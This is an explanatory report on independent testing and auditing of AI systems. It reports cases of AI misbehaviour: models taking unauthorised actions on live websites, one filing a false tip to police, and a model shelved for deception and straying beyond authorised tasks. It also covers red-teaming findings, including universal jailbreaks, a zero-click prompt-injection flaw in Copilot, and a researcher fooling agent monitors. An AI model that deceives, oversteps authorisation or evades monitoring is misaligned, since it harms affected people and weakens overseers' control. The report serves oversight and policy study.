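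The law covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But the New York law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool that scores badly, although other discrimination laws still apply.

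After the law took effect, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers, much as a job applicant might (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to applicants from 13.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules apply only if the tool's output largely determines the employer's decision, for example by counting for more than any other factor, and employers judge for themselves whether their tools meet that test. An employer with no published audit might use no such software, might have decided that its software falls outside the law, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell which explanation is right.

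Nearly all of the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may be fair by this measure, but the published audits may also be skewed toward good results, because an employer with a poor result had a strong reason to decide that the law didn't apply to it.

CDT concludes that the law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The law's record is weaker evidence against audits in general, because few employers published one. It does show what can happen when a company decides whether it needs an audit and can carry on as before after a bad one. The Frontier Model Forum's approach largely leaves developers to decide whether they need an audit.

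### What critics want from an assessment

CDT warns that an assessment system could also overlook the most important causes of risk or neglect the harms that affect people most. Avoiding both would require covering everyday harms as well as disasters. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports CDT's concern that the industry's proposals mostly address catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights. For example, a bank's AI agent could pass every test for help with biological weapons and still treat customers worse because of their race. CDT also warns that companies might capture the system or use it to keep out smaller competitors.

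An assessment also needs something to make the company act on it. Miranda Bogen, who runs CDT's AI Governance Lab and used to lead responsible AI strategy at Meta, says outside testers can't change what companies do "without a complementary suite of tools". A regulator with the power to order fixes would be one such tool.

*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a critique of New York State's law on advanced AI, says assessors should check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, whether its test results are accurate, whether its safeguards survive a determined attack, and whether the framework would control the risks even if the developer followed it perfectly. It says that checking whether the developer follows its framework isn't enough by itself.

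Critics of weak audits would have reason to change their minds if companies regularly failed them and then delayed a release or withdrew a product. Supporters would have reason to worry if almost every company passed and certified products caused as much harm as uncertified ones. In New York, researchers could compare hiring at employers that published an audit with hiring at similar firms in a city without the law, before and after 2023. They would have to account for the possibility that the employers who published were the ones with good results.

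## Does outside testing find failures that developers missed?

Outside testers have found serious flaws in AI products that were already on sale, so developers' own testing misses some. It is harder to say how often this happens, or whether the developers would have caught the same flaws a little later. Developers have also found serious failures without outside help, and some failures went undetected for months.

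### What would count as proof

An outsider's finding proves that a developer missed a flaw if the developer had tested for it without finding it and wouldn't have found it before it could do harm, which usually means before release, or at least before an attacker discovers it.

Suppose an outside tester finds that the bank's agent reveals other customers' balances when it handles joint accounts. If the bank had never tested joint accounts, its test plan had a gap. If it had run 500 tests on joint accounts and seen no leak, its tests were too weak. If an engineer had already logged the leak and planned to fix it before launch, the tester found nothing new. If the bank was going to test joint accounts the following week, the tester saved the bank a week.

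It seems fair to ask outside testers to find more than a gap in the test plan, because weak tests are a more serious problem. The bank can close a gap by adding a line to its plan, but weak tests cast doubt on all the other clean results it got from them. Still, noticing what nobody thought to test is one of the main reasons to bring in outsiders.

Published reports seldom contain enough information to establish that an outside tester found a failure the developer had missed. The tester usually can't see the developer's internal list of known faults, so it can't tell which findings are new. The developer can tell, but it has reasons to keep the list private, since publishing it would help attackers and might help people suing the company. System cards often give outside tests their own sections, as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card does for Irregular, CAISI and UK AISI, but a list of results doesn't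 show which ones were new to the developer. Nobody can observe whether the developer would have found a flaw in time on its own, because its staff stop looking for the flaw once the tester reports it.

Readers can also wrongly assume that a developer missed a failure when it knew about the failure but hadn't disclosed it. In September 2026 the public learned that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Glyn Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months.

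A developer could easily check which of an outside tester's findings are new to it. Before the test starts, it could give a neutral party a dated, sealed list of the flaws it already knows about, to be compared with the tester's report. To learn whether its own staff would have found the remaining flaws in time, it could withhold the report from them for a few weeks while they kept looking. That delay would be reasonable only for a product that customers couldn't use yet.

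### Flaws that outsiders found

One of the clearest cases is ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and uses a computer for the user. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, got early access to learn how the product worked, then attacked the version OpenAI released in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws. An attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's attack worked about half the time.

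CAISI's staff at first thought that OpenAI's protections made both flaws useless to an attacker, and changed their minds only after further analysis. An in-house tester could easily have found the same flaws and dismissed them as harmless, so developers can miss a flaw by misjudging it even after they have seen it.

UK AISI worked with OpenAI for longer and with much deeper access. From May to August 2025, it attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI also switched off some protections, including the system that bans suspicious accounts, so that UK AISI could attack parts of the safeguards separately. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports. They described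 universal jailbreaks, which are single attacks that work on many requests, and faults in the product's set-up that let harmful material through without triggering moderation.

OpenAI points out that real attackers wouldn't have had this access and would have found some of the failures much harder to discover, so the public was probably in less danger than a dozen reports might suggest. That doesn't excuse OpenAI's own testers for missing the failures, since they presumably had the same access and more. But some of the dozen flaws would probably have been found anyway, because OpenAI was strengthening its safeguards between rounds and says they also went through more than 5,000 hours of testing in three other campaigns.

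UK AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards again in 2026, this time the ones meant to stop GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks. OpenAI says UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that produced forbidden content across the malicious requests in the test. OpenAI had supplied those requests, so it had not overlooked this category of misuse. OpenAI doesn't say in its account whether its own red team had tried an attack of similar strength. The Decoder summarised the result as a jailbreak that bypassed every safeguard, which is fair for this set of requests but is broader than the test supports.

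In early 2025, researchers at Aim Security, a start-up, found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. They had no inside access or cooperation from Microsoft. The flaw could have let a stranger extract confidential data without the user clicking on anything. The product had been on sale for more than a year, and the attack evaded Microsoft's existing filter for prompt injections. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, repaired it and said that no customers had been affected.

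The attack on Anthropic's agent monitoring, described earlier, also revealed weaknesses new to the company. A METR researcher playing the part of a misbehaving AI model disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors couldn't read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR (2026) has since reported that with access to these, the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR concludes that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

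The table compares the five cases against the standard of proof.

| Case | Had the developer tested for this? | Had it missed the flaw so far? | Would it have found the flaw in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, tested by CAISI | Yes, it had tested the product's security | Apparently, since OpenAI called the flaws new | Not before release. Nobody knows whether it would have beaten an attacker to them |
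| OpenAI's biological safeguards, tested by UK AISI | Yes, at length | Probably in some cases, but OpenAI gives no breakdown | Unclear, because the safeguards were still changing |
| GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, tested by UK AISI | Probably, since it supplied the malicious requests | OpenAI doesn't say | Unclear |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, tested by Aim Security | Probably, since it had a filter against this type of attack | Apparently | Not before release. Microsoft reported no harm to customers |
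| Anthropic's agent monitoring, tested by METR | Unclear for these particular weaknesses | Yes | Unclear, but current models would have struggled to exploit them |

ChatGPT Agent and Copilot are the strongest cases, because both products had already passed whatever checks their makers required for release. The ChatGPT Agent account comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that its partnership with the government works. But OpenAI has no obvious reason to exaggerate how much its own staff missed, so its account is more credible on this point.

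The five cases show that outsiders sometimes find failures that developers missed, even at companies with large safety teams, but they show very little about how often this happens. Outsiders and developers both like to publicise a discovery that led to a fix. Tests rarely make the news if they found only problems the developer already knew about, or if the developer kept the results private.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

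A developer can also run its tests properly but draw the wrong conclusion from them. METR has reviewed Anthropic's assessments of its own models for such mistakes at least five times. The first review was in October 2025, and METR (2026) published another in March.

The simplest example is in the May 2026 review, where METR noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". The survey asked how people used Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic had partly relied on it to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research and development. METR's other criticisms were more serious. The survey had too few respondents and answer options, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer similar questions inaccurately. Anthropic's argument also ignored the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it.

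METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a major field. Anthropic's conclusion about the risk was therefore probably right, but its report didn't include enough evidence to show this.

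METR made a similar criticism in October, about a different danger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the chance that its models would cause a catastrophe because they were misaligned, meaning that they pursued aims their developers didn't intend. Its argument went roughly like this:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide from testers.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
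3. Severe misalignment that it doesn't know about, and that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, is very unlikely.
4. If a model does misbehave, Anthropic's monitoring and other protections will probably prevent much of the harm.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low in July 2026, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did.

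The disagreement about why the risk is low affects what to expect from the next model. The risk may stay low if good safeguards are the reason, but if the reason is the models' limited abilities, it will rise as they improve, and they are improving quickly.

It isn't clear that Anthropic had missed much here. Its own report acknowledges that models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Anthropic thought its conclusion held despite these gaps in its evidence, while METR gave that evidence much less weight. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could find weak arguments in it but not flaws that Anthropic had failed to write down.

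METR had much more information for its next review. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with access to scores for unreleased models, internal estimates and interviews with staff. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but it thought the August report had understated how fast progress was accelerating. It also thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had accused Anthropic in May of ignoring this possibility.

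A longer METR report, released the same day, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that a faster build-up of computing power for training hadn't caused it.

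Anthropic had probably not missed the trend, since much of the data came from Anthropic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. On November 10 Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

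An outside review can be very useful even when the developer already has the facts. Employees may know that progress is speeding up while the company plays this down in its official risk report, and a reviewer who sees both what employees know and what the report says can point out the discrepancy. Such a review checks the company's honesty and judgement, but it shouldn't count as evidence that outsiders find flaws that insiders can't.

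The public also has to take much of METR's finding on trust, because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help other companies speed up too. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that outsiders mostly don't know how convincing the data is. If METR made a mistake as simple as the one it caught in Anthropic's survey, outsiders might not be able to spot it.

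### Failures that developers found themselves

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Reuters described the tests as internal, so OpenAI appears to have caught a serious failure through its own testing before release. This is good evidence that a developer can find serious problems in its own model and be willing to act on them.

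Anthropic also found its best-known failures itself. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of the company's own records turned up the three break-ins at outside organisations mentioned earlier. An outside firm had built the tests in which they happened, so involving an outsider had not prevented them.

But that first review was incomplete, because Anthropic had searched the records with an AI agent, which missed a set of tests in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found the missing records in August while collecting files to send to METR. These records showed a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2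 million for Claude to review, and the company found no other incident as serious.

Anthropic's staff found the fourth incident, but they were looking in the right place because an outsider had asked for the files, which METR hadn't yet examined. It's therefore hard to say who should get the credit. The prospect of an outside investigation can lead a developer to find a failure even if the investigators find nothing themselves, and a count of who reported each failure would miss this benefit. Anthropic has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate the incidents independently.

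The wider search also shows the developer's biggest advantage, which is access to the records. No outside tester with three weeks of access to a model could check what it did in 481 million runs. But outsiders can see how the model behaves in their own tests. In August, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's cyber tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* acknowledges. Anthropic's search of its own files might never have found this separate incident. The type of failure wasn't completely new, though, since Anthropic had disclosed its first three break-ins five days earlier.

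Having the records doesn't guarantee that a developer will look at them promptly. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary on the company's risk report, highlights Anthropic's disclosure that it had failed to notice a gap in one of its filters for eleven months. Anthropic also revised an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks for the worse.

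A developer that takes two months to notice a false tip to the police can't claim that its own monitoring is enough. But outside testers didn't prevent or quickly expose that failure either. It's hard to see how a short test before release would have, though someone with continuing access to the logs might have.

### Estimating what both sides missed

Lists of cases leave out flaws that nobody has found, but a method called capture-recapture can give a rough estimate of how many flaws an AI system has. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later catch some more. If a large share of the second catch is marked, the first catch must have included a large share of the fish in the lake.

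The following numbers are an illustration. Suppose a developer's own team finds 40 flaws in a system. An outside team, working separately, finds 30, of which 12 are also on the developer's list. The outsiders have found 12 of the developer's 40 flaws, or 30%. If they are equally good at finding all the other flaws, then their 30 flaws are 30% of the total, and the total is about 100. In general, if the insiders find *n*₁ flaws, the outsiders find *n*₂ and both find *m*, the estimated total is

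*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws. The outside testers found 18 that the developer had missed, and about 42 remain unfound. With counts this small, chance has a large effect on the estimate. Even if all the method's assumptions hold, the 95% range for the total is roughly 65 to 130.

The estimate's main assumption is that every flaw is equally easy to find, which is almost never true. Both teams will find the obvious flaws, so the overlap, *m*, will be larger than their skill at finding the difficult ones would suggest. A larger *m* gives a smaller total, so the estimate is too low.

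The same counts could easily come from a system with 140 flaws:

| | Number of flaws | Found by insiders | Found by outsiders | Found by both | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy flaws | 30 | 18 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Hard flaws | 110 | 22 | 15 | 3 | 76 |
| Total | 140 | 40 | 30 | 12 | 82 |

In this example the two teams work independently. Each finds at least half of the easy flaws, but the insiders find only 20% of the hard ones and the outsiders about 14%. The bottom row has the same 40, 30 and 12 as before, so the formula still gives 100. But 82 flaws remain unfound, almost twice as many as the estimate suggested, and nearly all of them are hard ones. A flaw that neither team had any chance of finding wouldn't affect the counts.

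The estimate can also be too high. If the developer tells the outsiders which flaws it already knows about so that they don't waste time on them, the overlap will shrink even though the number of flaws hasn't changed. With an overlap of 4 rather than 12, the formula would give 300. The overlap also shrinks if the insiders mostly test the model while the outsiders mostly test the product around it. To get a usable estimate, a developer has to let both teams search the same system without sharing their findings, which may mean paying two teams to find the same flaws.

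Flaws in AI are also harder to count than fish, because two jailbreaks with different wording might exploit one weakness or two. If the developer decides that three of the 12 shared flaws are really different, the overlap falls to nine and the estimated total rises from 100 to 133. A rude reply and a stolen password also count equally, although one serious flaw among the outsiders' 18 could easily matter more than everything else on either list.

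No AI developer seems to have published the numbers needed for this calculation, and the nearest substitutes come from ordinary software. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) found that, over about three years, bug bounty reports accounted for 28% of the security flaws that Google repaired and announced in Chrome, and 24% of those that Mozilla repaired in Firefox. Both companies had skilled security staff, so outsiders added a good deal. But these figures don't show how many of the same flaws the staff would soon have found themselves.

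In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris studied more than 4,300 software flaws and reported that different people independently found 15% to 20% of them at least twice within a year. In the illustration above, both teams found 12 of the 58 known flaws, or about 21%, so the invented overlap is not far from that range. The real overlap might be higher if companies left flaws open for longer, because people rarely rediscover a flaw after it is fixed.

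In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2000), Briand, El Emam and colleagues compared capture-recapture estimates with the known number of defects in inspected documents. With too few inspectors, none of the capture-recapture models was accurate enough, and some badly underestimated the number of defects. One inside team and one outside team count as only two inspectors, so a developer that wants a reliable estimate would need several teams working separately. It should treat any figure from two teams as closer to a minimum.

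## Do developers fix what outsiders report?

Microsoft repaired the Copilot flaw after Aim Security reported it, and OpenAI strengthened its biological safeguards between rounds of UK AISI's attacks. Both companies had reason to publicise these repairs, so the two cases are a poor guide to what usually happens. Stephen Casper and three co-authors reviewed more than three years of published tests and looked for public evidence that anyone had acted on them. Harvard University's Belfer Center published their study, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, in November 2026.

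The answer matters for the case for independent audits, because its fourth premise is that verified findings change what companies do.

### The Belfer Center's count

The team collected reports on the most advanced models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, then narrowed down the findings in them.

| What the team counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports published from March 2023 to August 2026 | 449 |
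| Distinct findings in those reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that could be a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Findings among the 211 that met criteria for significant risk, which the team had set in advance | 179 |
| Findings among the 179 with no specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86.0%) |

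Only 25 of the 179 findings had a response that counted as "specific and proportionate". The response had to be a particular mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to document it publicly and attribute it explicitly. A statement that the company takes safety seriously wouldn't qualify.

Governments did little more. The team found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings (19%) to some extent, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

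The 86% isn't the share of flaws that companies left unfixed. If a developer quietly retrained its model after reading a report, or announced a new filter without mentioning who had shown the need for it, the study counts no response. Suppose companies fixed a share *r* of the 179 problems and documented a share *q* of those fixes in the way the study requires. Then

*r* × *q* = 25/179 ≈ 0.14.

Companies fixed 14% of the problems if they documented every fix, 28% if they documented half, and 70% if they documented one in five. The count can't show which figure is closest to the truth. Some of the 25 documented responses may not be real fixes, since a company can announce a new safeguard that doesn't work.

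Developers can have innocent reasons for not documenting a fix. A detailed description of a repaired filter can help the next attacker, and the developer may already have been working on the repair when the report arrived. Some findings may have needed no repair because the company had replaced the model. Developers had also had only a few months to respond to findings published in the summer of 2026. The study covers only published reports. When testers work privately with a developer, as UK AISI did with OpenAI, their findings are probably more likely to lead to a fix and less likely to appear in the sample.

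Still, a developer could easily state in a system card which outside finding led to which change. Without that information, a bank choosing a model can't tell whether a reported fault was fixed, so it has to assume the fault may still be there and repeat the test itself. The study therefore gives the fourth premise little support, but doesn't refute it.

The Belfer Center team also compared AI testing with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concluded that companies would respond more consistently if AI had similar formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. Kalkar and colleagues include such a procedure in their plan for IVOs. A company would have to document what it had done about an adverse finding and why, and submit this to the IVO and the body that licenses IVOs before the IVO tested the fixes. The retest would also check that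 the repair hadn't broken something else. This would remove most of the uncertainty about *q*, at least for the licensing body, which would see the full record.

### Reporting a flaw without an invitation

Many of those 449 reports came from organisations that developers know well, but a stranger has a harder time reporting a flaw. A customer of the bank might find a way to make its agent show other people's balances, suspect that the fault is in the underlying model rather than the bank's software, and want to tell the model's developer.

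The first difficulty is finding out where to send the report. For *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about the existing channels, particularly those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of problem. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), for example, directs reports of security flaws to an online form and jailbreaks to an email address, but its 2026 bug bounty rules give a different address for jailbreaks. Partly because of this confusion, many people post their jailbreaks on social media instead.

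The customer then has to fill in a form, and each organisation asks for different information. The form for one of OpenAI's bounties has seven fields, and the one from MITRE, an American research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI, has 53. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, and how and from where the person accessed it. Of these details, most forms have a field only for the model's name, which the bank's customer may not know.

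Researchers who report a flaw also reveal that they looked for it, and the terms of service of leading AI companies forbid a lot of safety research. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) describes companies suspending researchers who report flaws. Suspending an account ends the research even if nobody sues. The paper reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection, although many prominent companies had promised at the White House in 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

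The U.S. Justice Department said in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. But Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. For example, someone who gets a chatbot to give racist advice hasn't broken into a computer, so it's unclear whether the policy would protect them.

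A flaw in one model often exists in similar models too, but a report of it may reach only one company. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, and Anthropic's policy asks anyone who finds a flaw affecting several AI services to report it to each company separately. A customer reporting in their spare time may not fill in every company's form, so some affected companies may never hear about the flaw.

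### Four remedies and their progress

In 2025, Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors proposed a standard flaw report, legal protection for good-faith research, broader bounties, and a centre to coordinate disclosure. By late 2026, companies and researchers had made some progress on the first three, but much less on the centre.

A standard report would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy it violates. For bad answers, it would also include how often they appear, so the developer can tell a one-off from a regular problem. *FLARE-AI* turns this idea into an open-source online form with six required questions and up to 30 in all. The first questions cover whether anyone has been harmed, whether someone could exploit the flaw deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the flaw involves such material, the form directs the reporter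 to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.

The form was still an early demonstration in 2026. CERT, a long-established centre for coordinating responses to software flaws, helped develop it, as did MITRE, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Several of the organisations involved have committed to connecting their systems to it. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

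This kind of legal protection is called a safe harbour. Under the 2025 proposal, a company would promise not to take legal action unless there was evidence that the researcher had broken its published rules. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched a safe harbour for AI research that goes further in some respects. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if someone else pursues a claim against them.

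Adoption is voluntary, and HackerOne named no adopters at the launch. Anthropic, a HackerOne customer, apparently hadn't adopted the AI safe harbour by May. When Anthropic (2026) closed its older reporting programme that month, the programme's entry on HackerOne listed an earlier safe harbour for ordinary security research but left the field for the AI safe harbour blank. The AI safe harbour also covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so somebody testing the bank's agent might need protection from both the bank and the model's developer.

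Bounties have changed the most. Longpre and Appel wanted developers to pay for safety flaws as well as security flaws, and in March 2026 OpenAI opened a public bounty that does so (OpenAI, 2026). It covers, for instance, prompt injections that make an OpenAI agent leak a user's data, provided the attack works at least half the time. An attack that works one time in ten wouldn't qualify, even though a malicious web page using it would hijack about 100 of the 1,000 agents that read it.

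OpenAI's public bounty excludes general jailbreaks. The company will consider some other flaws case by case, if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition favours flaws that resemble ordinary software bugs, because a behavioural tendency, such as an agent's cruelty to people in debt, may have no discrete fix.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic pay for the most dangerous jailbreaks through private programmes. In 2026, OpenAI doubled its reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biological safeguards. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a similar jailbreak and gives accepted applicants free access to a model for testing. But applicants must sign a non-disclosure agreement that forbids them from revealing any flaw without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. There are good reasons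 to keep a working jailbreak for biological weapons secret, but weaker reasons to hide that someone found one and the company fixed it. Without that information, the public can't judge how well the programme works.

Longpre and Appel proposed a coordination centre that would receive reports and pass them to every company affected. Nobody seems to have built one for AI. CERT and similar bodies do this for ordinary software and have begun to accept reports of AI flaws. *FLARE-AI* can send one report to dozens of developers and agencies, but the reporter still chooses the recipients, and the tool doesn't store reports centrally, so it can't follow up when a company fails to reply.

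### Cathedral and Anthropic

A company that invites outsiders to look for flaws and promises not to sue them can still disagree with them about what the invitation allowed. In October 2026, Cathedral, a start-up that sells cyber operations to the US government, told Anthropic that it had broken into Anthropic's internal systems. It did so under a bounty programme that Anthropic runs through HackerOne. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's staff tried for a few days without success before its AI agents found a way in through other companies' business software in under 12 hours.

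Cathedral said its agents had reached meeting transcripts, information on salaries and job offers, and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had entered a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said the agents hadn't reached its source code, its models' weights or customers' conversations.

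According to Inc. Russia's summary of Washington Post reporting, Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Both could be right, since Cathedral could have looked at very little data and still left something out of its report.

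Under the bounty rules that Anthropic published in May 2026, researchers may exploit a flaw no further than is "minimally required" to prove that it exists. They must avoid looking at data, keep none of it, and report any accidental access. Read strictly, the rules make it hard to justify opening salary records. But the severity of a flaw depends on what an attacker could reach through it, and a researcher who stops after proving that the flaw exists can't show that it exposes salary records. The rules don't specify how many systems a researcher may enter to demonstrate a flaw's severity.

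Anthropic's rules are also unclear about software that other companies run. Its disclosure policy excludes systems belonging to its service providers, but its bounty rules offer a discretionary $100 for flaws that an outside company fixes with Anthropic coordinating, which implies that some such reports are welcome. In the published accounts, Anthropic complained about incomplete disclosure, not about where Cathedral had looked.

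The safe harbour also applies only if Anthropic decides, at its "sole discretion", that the researcher acted in good faith. A company needs some control over this, because otherwise any thief who was caught could claim to be a researcher. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had an interest in making the intrusion look small. Cathedral had recently won contracts with three federal agencies and had an interest in making it look alarming. A neutral reviewer could compare Cathedral's report with both companies' logs and establish whether it left anything out. The 2025 proposal would also help, because it makes protection depend on evidence that a researcher broke the rules rather than on the company's opinion of the researcher.

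Anthropic seems to have acted quickly on the flaws themselves. It said that its monitoring had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. It disconnected the affected services and restored them only after their suppliers confirmed the fixes. This is close to the specific, public response that the Belfer Center team usually couldn't find for flaws in models. Part of the difference may be that a supplier can fix a particular software flaw, while a model trained to resist one jailbreak may still be vulnerable to the next.

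Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's findings and called them serious, and he thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security gave Anthropic credit for its response, but told TechRadar that the real measure was "independent verification that those attack paths are closed". According to Anthropic, the suppliers whose software had let Cathedral in confirmed that the paths were closed.

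## How much protection do external guardrails add?

A deployer that can't be sure the developer will fix a reported flaw can put a guardrail around the model to try to catch attacks that exploit the flaw. The guardrail adds protection only when it stops an attack the model would have let through, so its value depends on how many of those attacks it stops.

### Two layers that each fail 10% of the time

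Suppose attackers send the bank's agent 1,000 jailbreaks. The model lets 100 through, and the guardrail, tested separately on the same 1,000, also misses 100. If the two fail independently, the guardrail misses 10% of the 100 that get past the model, so 10 attacks succeed, or 1% of the total. If the guardrail misses the same 100 as the model, all 100 succeed, or 10%, and the guardrail adds no protection. If the guardrail is especially good at catching the attacks that the model misses, fewer than 10 succeed. The guardrail's detection rate on the full 1,000 is 90% in all three cases.

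Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. If the layers fail at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, they fail together at the rate

*p*₁ × *p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two layers each fail 10% of the time, the chance that both fail at once is 1% + 9% × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their failures. A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%, more than five times the 1% for independent layers.

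The assumption of independence matters even more with more layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that failure rates multiply only if the layers fail independently. Five layers that each fail one time in 100 would all fail together one time in ten billion if they were independent, but still one time in 100 if the same attacks fooled all five.

A vendor's detection rate therefore doesn't measure how much protection the bank is buying. *SelfGrader* (2026), which proposes a new detector, reports the share of jailbreaks that get past the guardrail and the share that get past both the guardrail and the model. The bank also needs to know what share succeed without a guardrail. If 20% of attacks work without the guardrail and 5% work with it, the guardrail has stopped three-quarters of the attacks that would have succeeded.

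### Do the layers miss the same attacks?

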